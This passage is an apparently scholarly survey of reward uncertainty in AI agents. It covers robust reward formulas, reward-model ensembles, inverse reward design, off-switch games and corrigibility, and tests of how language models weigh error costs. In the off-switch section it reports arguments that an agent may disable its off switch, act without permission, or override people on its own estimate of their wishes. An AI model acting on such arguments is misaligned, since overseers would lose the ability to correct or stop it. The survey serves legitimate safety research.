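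The solution takes two steps. Let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution proportional to p × exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low values of r. Writing out the divergence of Q from Q* and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p) = β × KL(Q, Q*) − β × ln Z.

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q*. The lowest value the adversary can reach is therefore

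−β × ln E[exp(−r/β)].

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes this formula as the reward for training a language model when the reward model's scores are uncertain. The paper shows that the formula connects three rules developers already used to combine the scores of an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task. The formula approaches the ensemble's mean score as β grows and its lowest score as β shrinks to zero. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

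Suppose five reward models score ACT at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and −1.2, perhaps because L is small in four of them and 22,000 in the other. The mean is 0.4 and the minimum is −1.2.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.04 | −2.82 |

The two versions agree when β is large but choose differently when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the variance penalty gives ACT a score far below the lowest of the five models' scores, and Hahami and colleagues note that no weighting of the models could justify it. They still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give very little information about the finer shape of a distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%.

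In this framework, caution comes from imagining an adversary, not from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with the signs reversed, β × ln E[exp(r/β)], which raises an option's score when its reward is uncertain.

### What a heavy-tailed loss does to the formula

For the clean-up, r is 1 − L/10,000, so the formula uses the average of exp(L/(10,000β)). This is the moment generating function of L at 1/(10,000β), which is infinite if L is heavy-tailed. ACT's robust score is therefore minus infinity at every finite β, even if L has a modest mean. If L has a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, ACT is better by 0.7 on the ordinary average, but its robust score remains minus infinity however large β becomes.

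The reason is that KL divergence barely rises when very rare events become much more likely, which also underlies Kwa and colleagues' theorem on proxy rewards. With an index of 1.5, L has a 1 in a billion chance of exceeding a billion. If the adversary makes this a million times as likely, raising the chance to 1 in 1,000, the divergence is only about 0.013. But losses above a billion average 3 billion, so the mean of L rises by 3 million and the value of ACT falls by 300. The adversary can repeat this with higher thresholds and push the value down without limit. CVaR stays finite here because its adversary can make those losses at most 20 times as likely.

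A cap on L makes the formula finite, but the cap then determines the choice. With the same distribution, the agent chooses HOLD once the cap exceeds about 62,000 if β is 1, or about 690,000 if β is 10. The mean of L is below 3,000 in both cases. An ensemble also gives a finite answer because it contains only a few scores, but this hides the problem without solving it.

The same condition, an infinite moment generating function, has now appeared in three places.

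| Result | Quantity averaged | Tail that makes the average infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman's price of future consumption | exp(−ηY), where Y is the logarithm of future consumption | Very low consumption |
| The best score a policy can reach under a KL penalty, from Kwa and colleagues | exp(U/β), where U is the proxy reward | Very high scores |
| The KL-robust value of an option | exp(−r/β), where r is the uncertain reward | Very large losses |

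This link follows from the three formulas, but Hahami and colleagues don't state it. They suggest CVaR as an alternative for heavy-tailed rewards, where they expect estimates based on the exponential formula to be unstable.

The methods in the last two rows have nearly opposite problems. With heavy tails, a KL penalty on the policy can protect too little, while a KL-robust reward makes the agent refuse everything that carries the risk.

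The effect of a heavy tail depends on its direction, though. Liang and Yu also use a KL penalty, but their formula averages the exponential of minus the cost. An enormous cost adds almost nothing to that average, so a heavy tail of costs is not a problem. Their system chooses what to generate and can avoid high-cost results.

### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the three ensemble rules, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate human raters. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its judgements, and in some tests reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers.

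With ensembles of 44-million-parameter models, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved the final result over a single reward model, by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, though, the quality of the answers selected by the mean eventually declined, while the minimum and the variance penalty avoided this decline. The mean is vulnerable because a single member with a large enough error can raise it.

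The pessimistic rules also reduced the need for a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. With a penalty weight of 0.01, they prevented the decline without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. Coste and colleagues warn that the minimum can sometimes be too conservative, but in these tests it always did at least as well as a single model.

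Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached less optimistic conclusions with preference data from real people. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five times. The models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

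Summaries produced with an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Coste and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning, so their ensembles may have been less diverse than possible. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall.

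These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The result about the errors the ensembles missed is more lasting.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble to train a language model to give helpful answers. About half of the model's answers then contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five members of the ensemble tended to favor shorter summaries and fewer numbers, and at least three tended to favor lists, so disagreement among them gave little warning.

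*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, when rewards are bounded, a growing ensemble removes its members' independent errors. If the members share a bias, training converges to the best policy for the biased average.

In the clean-up example, suppose five reward models set L at 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, roughly the storage cost of the records. Their scores for ACT range from 0.9958 to 0.9962, so the clean-up runs even under the most pessimistic ensemble rule, which uses the minimum. The variance of the scores is 0.00000002, and a variance penalty would need a weight of about 50 million to change the decision. If the true L is 20,000, all five models badly underestimate it, even though their scores are nearly identical.

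Pessimism assumes that the expected error in a reward is no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty, as Singha (2026) states in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. Singha's method combines disagreement between value estimates with disagreement between simulated human raters, and it greatly reduced reward hacking in small simulated worlds. Asking several raters helps if some of them know what the records are worth, but not if they all rely on the same storage bill.

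### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Disagreement between models is a poor warning far from the training data, where several models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An alternative is to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and they subtract its error from the reward model's score.

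They used a language model with 3 billion parameters and selected one of up to 512 answers. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

| Test, with 512 answers | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
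| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution didn't reduce average accuracy in these tests. On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer than 512 answers, while the combined method scored higher with 512. But on the two harder tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. Pessimism reduced the harm from a bad reward model on those tests but didn't make the model useful.

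Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest was wrong and was not in the required format, while the penalty favoured a short answer that was. They also found that a more accurate second network could work less well, because it learned to reproduce unusual answers too.

Yu and colleagues apply their penalty to each answer separately. They argue that an earlier method, which kept the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base model's, was too conservative because it penalised good unusual answers as much as bad ones. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a related measure of distance during training. Their reward model compresses each answer into a representation that keeps mainly what predicts human preferences. Answers that exploited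 the reward model tended to lie far from ordinary answers in this representation, so the method penalises that distance. The researchers prove that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

These methods can catch some errors that an ensemble's members share, if the answers that exploit those errors look unusual. The clean-up might not look unusual. If staff run the same command every week on unimportant databases, it will look familiar when the agent runs it on irreplaceable records.

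### Fine-tuning on the worst cases

CVaR can also replace the average score as the goal of training. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) starts by training on every example in a batch, then gradually discards the better results until the model is learning mainly from its worst ones. The early phase matters because it gives the model successes to learn from.

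They tested the method on GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which had to complete film reviews positively or continue offensive text without toxicity. They report higher scores than ordinary training across all prompts, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic ones. But a higher score isn't always a better answer. When one prompt described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, the risk-averse model continued that the acting "was fantastic" and that it would watch the film again and again. The review makes little sense, yet the scoring model gave it 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the output of ordinary training.

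Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence about the downside of this approach in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. Among other comparisons, they trained separate copies of a 70-million-parameter model on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of answers. The table gives each copy's average score on its worst 20% and worst 80% of answers. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Trained on | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
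|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

On film reviews, training on the worst 10% raised the score in the worst 20% of answers by 0.37 and lowered the broader average by 0.10. The size of that drop is uncertain because the scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 across five training runs. On the other two tasks, the more cautious training did better on both measures. A designer therefore can't assume that protecting the tail will lower the average, though these figures exclude the best 20% of answers.

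Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the desired level of caution as an input. On film reviews, it scored 0.67 in the worst 20% at a cautious setting and 0.90 in the worst 80% at a less cautious one, about as good as the best specialised copy at each level. An operator could use this input to make the same model more careful with medical records than with temporary files. But Liu and colleagues warn that their scores come mainly from other models, which are imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

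A disaster as rare as the one in the clean-up would be hard to train against in this way. A batch of 1,000 simulated runs has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case even the worst 10% of the batch can't teach the agent to avoid one. Measuring the risk takes many runs for the same reason. Bourigault and colleagues reduce the work by restarting a process from chosen points instead of always from the beginning, and on small benchmarks they needed only a quarter to half as many queries for the same accuracy. But when they tested reviews of financial calculations, where failures were rare, concentrating the tests on the tail was less accurate than concentrating them on the mean in 15 of 16 settings.

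Even with enough simulated disasters, what the agent learns would still depend on the value its reward model gives them. If the reward model sets L at 40, ACT is worth 0.96 in the worst 10% of runs, and training on those runs will teach the agent to choose ACT.

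## Agents that treat their reward function as uncertain

An agent whose software sets the loss L at 40 could treat that figure as evidence about what its designer wanted, rather than as the definition of the loss, and consider which other values the designer might have had in mind. It then has a reason to be careful about outcomes the designer never considered, and sometimes a reason to ask the designer about them.

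### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turns this idea into a calculation. The agent starts with the reward function that the designer wrote, a model of the environment in which the designer tested it, and a prior over the reward functions that the designer might really want. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in their own tests. If some candidate is the true reward function, the chance that the designer would write this particular proxy rises with

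exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward from the behaviour that the proxy produces in testing, and β measures the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the true reward. Two candidates that lead to the same behaviour in testing stay equally likely if they started that way, even if the designer wrote down only one of them.

For the clean-up agent, how much evidence the figure 40 provides about L depends on which databases the designer used in the tests. If the designer tried the agent only on databases with backups, L never affected the results, so the figure provides no evidence about L. If the designer watched the agent clean databases with irreplaceable records and was satisfied, the figure is evidence that L is below 10,000. It is hardly evidence that L is 40 rather than another value below 10,000, because all those values lead to the same choice. If β = 1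 and as many possible figures lead to ACT as to HOLD, the evidence favours an L of 2,000 over an L of 50,000 by about 38 to 1, but barely distinguishes 2,000 from 40.

The agent drew a sample of reward functions and planned for the worst of them (maximin over values) instead of averaging over the distribution. The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer's reward is 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. In the harder version, the robot sees only 50 numbers for each cell, and a program fits the designer's reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.

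A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava an arbitrary value and may drive straight through it. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the simpler tests, and in the harder tests it entered lava less often than the literal robot. In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the familiar terrains, because the classifier could label lava as the target. A clean-up agent could fail in the same way if its software labelled every database "routine" before the agent considered the reward.

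The robot cannot tell an unfamiliar danger from an unfamiliar opportunity, so it would also avoid a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. The method also fails if the prior assigns no probability to any reward function close to the true one. Inference is slow in complex environments because it requires solving a planning problem.

Planning for the worst case also depends on the reference point, meaning the behaviour whose value is set to 0. When L lies between 1,000 and 15,000 and HOLD is set to 0, ACT could be worth as little as −0.5, so the agent chooses HOLD. If the programmer sets ACT to 0 instead, HOLD could be worth as little as −0.9, so the agent chooses ACT. The researchers tried three reference points and got the best results with the robot's typical behaviour in training, although they expect the best one to depend on the situation.

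### Choosing what to ask

Minimax regret avoids the zero-point problem because it compares options under one reward function at a time. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) presents a system that uses minimax regret to choose both how to act and which questions to ask about rewards. It requires the probability that each action leads to each state, and upper and lower bounds on every reward. The bounds define the admissible set of reward functions.

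The system finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret by alternating between two calculations. The first finds the policy whose maximum regret is smallest over a short list of possible reward functions. The second searches the whole admissible set for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret, and adds it to the list. When the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list, that policy has the smallest maximum regret over the whole set.

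The system then asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its current range. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy, or the strongest alternative, would encounter that reward. A wide range therefore doesn't affect the choice if neither policy would encounter the reward.

On random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The ranges of possible rewards still had about 68% of their original total width at the end, so the system found the best policy while most of the uncertainty about rewards remained. A larger problem, allocating computing resources, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered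 only 12% of the combinations. When the system planned with maximin instead, its questions covered 68% of them and its policies were worse.

In the clean-up, the midpoint question is whether L is at least 8,000. If the answer is no, ACT is the better choice. If the answer is yes, L could still be anywhere from 8,000 to 15,000, and HOLD could have a regret of 0.2. Halving the range is a reasonable general method, but a designer who knows the break-even loss can do better by asking whether L is at least that large. Here the break-even loss is 10,000, so either answer would settle the choice.

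Regan and Boutilier assume that people answer correctly. Their exact calculation is practical only for small problems, though a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%. For rare disasters, a more serious limitation is that the system can ask only about rewards on its list. It will never ask about the destruction of records if nobody has listed that as a possible outcome.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to a person with caution about unfamiliar features. It extends a method by Mindermann and colleagues, which shows a person several candidate reward functions and asks which one leads to the best behaviour in a single environment. Liampas asked the same question for a whole batch of environments, updated the distribution over reward functions after each answer, and carried the result over to the next batch.

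In a small grid world, the older method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never identified the true reward exactly. The batch method identified it after one question when each batch contained ten environments. Counting questions overstates the batch method's advantage, because the person has to answer separately for each environment, so that one question required ten answers. With batches of five, the method needed 15 or 30 answers, depending on how many questions Liampas asked about each batch. It needed about 40 when later batches introduced features the agent had never seen.

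Until the agent had learned the reward function, its cautious planner chose routes with less uncertain rewards, but often gave up a lot of reward by doing so. Liampas calls this problem "blindness to success" and warns that an agent that avoids uncertainty strongly enough could even choose an action known to be harmful. The planner gave up much less reward once the answers had removed most of the uncertainty.

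### What an answer about L is worth

Questions take people's time, so the clean-up agent has to decide whether to ask at all. Let U = 1 − L/10,000, the value of ACT for a given L. An agent that learns L first will run the clean-up only if U is positive, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Without an answer, it gets E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. The answer is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

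This equals the expected loss the answer would prevent if the agent would otherwise choose ACT, or the expected gain it would allow if the agent would otherwise choose HOLD, whichever is smaller. The table gives the result for a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1,000.

| Tail index of L | Best choice without asking | Value without asking | Value with a free, correct answer | Most the agent should pay for the answer |
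|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ACT | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | ACT | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | ACT | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | HOLD | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | HOLD | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If asking carries a penalty of 0.1 units, asking is better than both ACT and HOLD when the index is 1.2 or less. When the index is 1.5 or 2, the agent should run the clean-up without asking.

In the last row, the agent can't run the clean-up without an answer, and it gains 0.67 on average when it gets one. Nobody has to choose a cap for L, because the data owner only has to say whether L is above 10,000.

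One answer may also apply to many decisions. If 10,000 databases all have the same unknown L, a single answer is worth about 100 units even with an index of 2. An agent that weighed the cost of asking against the answer's value for one clean-up at a time would never ask.

### The off-switch game

Asking whether L is above 10,000 amounts to asking for permission to run the clean-up. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses the same calculation to study whether a robot will let a person switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

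If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action would be harmful or beneficial. The robot then has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the person will press it only when the action is bad. As in the clean-up example, the gain from waiting over the better alternative is the smaller of the expected harm avoided by stopping bad actions and the expected benefit kept by allowing good ones.

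An agent that is certain L is 40 has no such reason. It values ACT at 0.996, so it expects a refusal only if the data owner makes a mistake. Unless it believes the owner never makes mistakes, it expects to do better by running the clean-up without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes, in a model where the person is only partly rational, that the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

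Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty about its reward function matches the evidence. If the designer exaggerates that uncertainty, the robot defers more readily but produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### When deferring stops being worthwhile

People sometimes give the wrong answer when an agent asks whether to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) showed that, for any beliefs and error rates, the robot should act without asking when the gains the person would wrongly block outweigh the losses the person would rightly block. In the clean-up with a tail index of 1.5, this means the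 agent should ask the data owner only if the owner is wrong less than about 8% of the time, even if asking carries no penalty.

When losses are heavy-tailed, the expected loss from asking depends on how the error rate changes with the stakes. The original off-switch paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one version of its formula, a data owner would approve a clean-up with an L of 110,000 only about once in 22,000 requests, and the chance falls exponentially as L grows. The expected loss from wrong approvals then stays finite however heavy the tail is. But if the owner wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests regardless of L, and the tail index is 1, asking has an expected value of minus infinity, as ACT does. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day out of habit may be closer to this second case.

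The agent may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The person knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
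|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The person then does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code, the average is 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person is better off with an assistant that sometimes doesn't ask.

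The assistant could also tell the person which code it has. The person could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. Similarly, a request to run the clean-up should include everything the agent has found out about the database. Sharing only part of the information is less reliable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the assistant defer less.

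Deference can fail for several other reasons:

- **Asking has a cost.** *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that the original result depends on free feedback, a rational person and a game played only once. It suggests that an agent that falls slightly short of full deference may still avoid the worst catastrophes. The clean-up table partly supports this, because an agent that pays 0.1 to ask does so in the rows with the heaviest tails.
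- **The agent can learn in other ways.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.
- **The agent may understand people's interests better than their instructions convey.** *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli and colleagues that such an agent can do more good by acting on its own estimate of what people want than by obeying them.
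- **The agent may not value learning.** Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises this possibility, and adds that an agent that does value learning may doubt that it will learn people's real preferences. Worst-case rules can cause the first problem. In the earlier example of a possible sale, an agent using maximin over values would rather commit itself to ACT than wait to find out whether the sale had gone through.

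Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a more basic objection. People want an off switch partly in case they made mistakes in the agent's code, but the argument for deference depends on them having programmed the agent's prior and reward model correctly. If the prior gives no weight to values of L above 10,000, the agent is uncertain about L but sure that ACT is right, so it has no reason to ask. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on fewer parts being correct, such as one small module that engineers have verified.

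Some later proposals therefore don't rely on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides the agent's utility into five parts and ranks deference and access to the off switch above the task, so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. The paper proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation even if the agent learns each part with some error, which partly answers Carey. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a similar ranking but keeps uncertainty, and adds that an agent should allow for people who can't rank every pair of outcomes. A data owner who has no idea whether L is above or below 10,000 may be one of them.

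With a strict ranking, nobody has to set a value for L to make the agent wait for permission. But someone must define deference precisely, because no amount of task reward can outweigh a mistake in that definition. For example, if the agent must wait for an answer and the data owner has left the company, the clean-up will never happen.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid disasters that its designers can't define in advance. The agent starts with a set of world models that each predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It also has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy that people already trust.

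At each step, the agent ranks the world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then applies maxmin expected utility to these models, choosing the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest. The agent defers to the mentor if its own worst-case value is zero or if a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better.

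The first main result is that, in the long run, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

The second result concerns safety. Take any kind of event that has never happened before and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause that event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The probability that it ever does so is at most

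(1 − s)/(c × w),

where s is the share of beliefs that the agent considers, w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c is the relative prior probability of a special "doom" model. The doom model matches the true one exactly until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof depends on the fact that no observation before the event can favor the true model over the doom model. If s is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the doom model among those it considers. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor. The agent never needs a value for L, because in the doom model all reward ends with the event.

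The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1 in 100 and c is 1 in 1,000, the agent has to consider 99.99999% of its beliefs to keep the probability below 1%. Letting the mentor make the early decisions would help, because the agent would start making its own decisions with more weight on the true model.

Both results assume that the true world is in the agent's set of models, that the mentor's policy is in a similar set, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. To conclude that the agent won't cause a particular catastrophe, people also have to trust the mentor not to cause it.

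The safety theorem gives only limited protection in the clean-up case. It defines an event by the history and the action taken, so the event here is running the clean-up on irreplaceable records, whether or not they are destroyed. If a member of staff has already done this once without harm, a precedent exists and the theorem no longer applies. The agent could then run the clean-up 10,000 times, with a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent is just as reluctant to be the first to do something useful.

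Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealisation. Its set of models can include every world a computer could simulate, and updating beliefs over such a set is intractable. The performance result covers only the long run and doesn't limit how many questions the agent asks. Cohen and Hutter suggest that practical approximations might keep the same properties, but an approximation could easily leave out the doom model, and the safety proof depends on that model remaining in the set at every step.

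## What language models do when error costs are unequal or missing

The methods in the last section have an agent calculate explicitly over possible rewards. Today, the clean-up agent is more likely to be a language model that works from written instructions and has no such calculation built in. The instructions may include L or omit it. During 2026, several research groups tested what models do in each case, mostly with two-way choices in which a probability and a cost ratio determine the right answer.

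### Stated probabilities and chosen actions

Yamin and colleagues turned rows from 20 public data sets, in fields such as finance, medicine and equipment failure, into 200 short case descriptions. The cases included a student at risk of dropping out. Six small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, first estimated the probability of an event from each description alone. In a fresh conversation, the model saw the same description with costs attached, estimated the probability again and decided whether to intervene. The researchers used five pairs of costs, ranging from a false alarm ten times as costly as a miss to a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm. They also presented each problem in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase or a bet.

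This design separates two errors. A model can change its probability when only the stakes have changed, or it can choose an action that doesn't follow from the probability it just gave. The untrained models made both errors. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, compared with half for a coin toss. The larger models did little better. Adding costs also moved the probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers.

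Reasoning step by step reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the action that those probabilities and the costs implied. The best three models trained to write out the calculation misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of problems presented in familiar ways. Models had little extra difficulty with unfamiliar subjects but more with unfamiliar presentations. Those trained to answer directly still chose the wrong action 16% to 43% of the time when the presentation was unlike any in their training. The models had therefore learned partly to recognise certain kinds of problem and only partly to apply a general rule.

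Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models become more careful as the stated penalty for a mistake rises. Ten models answered exam questions under a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and minus λ for a wrong answer, with λ as high as 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

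The models answered almost every question at every penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so a rise in confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Actual score | Score if software applied the threshold |
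|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Given the last column, an easy improvement would be to ask the model for its confidence and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold. This raised the scores of all ten models, but every score stayed below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining every time. The scores stayed negative because the models were too confident, which a correct decision rule can't fix. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

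These tests used 2025 models and only 128 of the hard questions at each penalty. Yamin and colleagues also cite evaluations in which frontier models were fairly coherent, so the failure may be less common in the strongest current systems.

Some models react to the size of a cost regardless of which error it applies to. Liu and colleagues gave four older open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, descriptions of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompts used three wordings and 11 cost ratios, ranging from a missed case being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to a false alarm being 20 times as bad as a missed case. A model should lean towards "high" as the cost of missed cases rises and towards "low" as the cost of false alarms rises.

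Both shifts occurred in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. The two larger models got the directions right with the original wording and failed with both paraphrases. In most of the other combinations, a bigger number moved the answers the same way whichever error it described. The researchers could tell from the models' internal activity which error the prompt called more costly, but that information didn't reliably affect the decision. A company that writes L into its agent's instructions should therefore check that the agent's choices change when L changes but not when somebody rewords the sentence.

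### Noticing that a cost is missing

In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both costs in half of the problems, as in the student example with the 45-minute intervention. The right response to these problems was again to name the missing cost or costs and make no decision.

Before fine-tuning, when the models answered directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or recognized that nothing was missing, on 11% to 43% of items. A model that always answered that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. Reasoning step by step or seeing a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%. After fine-tuning with short answers, the smallest Gemma model scored 85%, and the other five scored between 93% and 99.7%.

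The models that learned to spot missing costs were worse at using complete ones, choosing the wrong action on 12% to 27% of the complete problems. The researchers therefore combined two fine-tuned models. The first checks whether the problem gives both costs. If one is missing, it names the cost, gives a probability and stops. Otherwise, it passes the problem to the second model, which was trained only on complete problems and writes out the calculation before choosing. For five of the six base models, this system handled 88% to 99% of items correctly from start to finish, while the first model alone handled 78% to 94% across all six. For the smallest Gemma model, the two-model system did no better than the single model.

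This is good evidence that even small models can learn to notice a missing number. But the prompt in the experiment always named the event and the possible actions, so the model never had to think of the bad outcome itself. The clean-up agent may face a harder problem, because its instructions might not mention that records can be destroyed.

### The costs implied by a default

A system that makes recommendations without being given the costs of errors still balances false positives against false negatives, and that balance implies a cost ratio. Liu and colleagues measured this balance by leaving the costs out of their prompts. Llama-3.1-8B labelled as high risk 88% of the patients who developed diabetes and 51% of those who didn't. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 98% and 72%.

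Suppose 350 of 1,000 patients will develop diabetes. By default, the Qwen model finds 35 more of them than the Llama model but raises about 137 more false alarms. Its default is better if a missed case is more than 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and worse otherwise. A clinic that picks one of these models without weighing the two kinds of error is implicitly assuming that the ratio is above or below 3.9.

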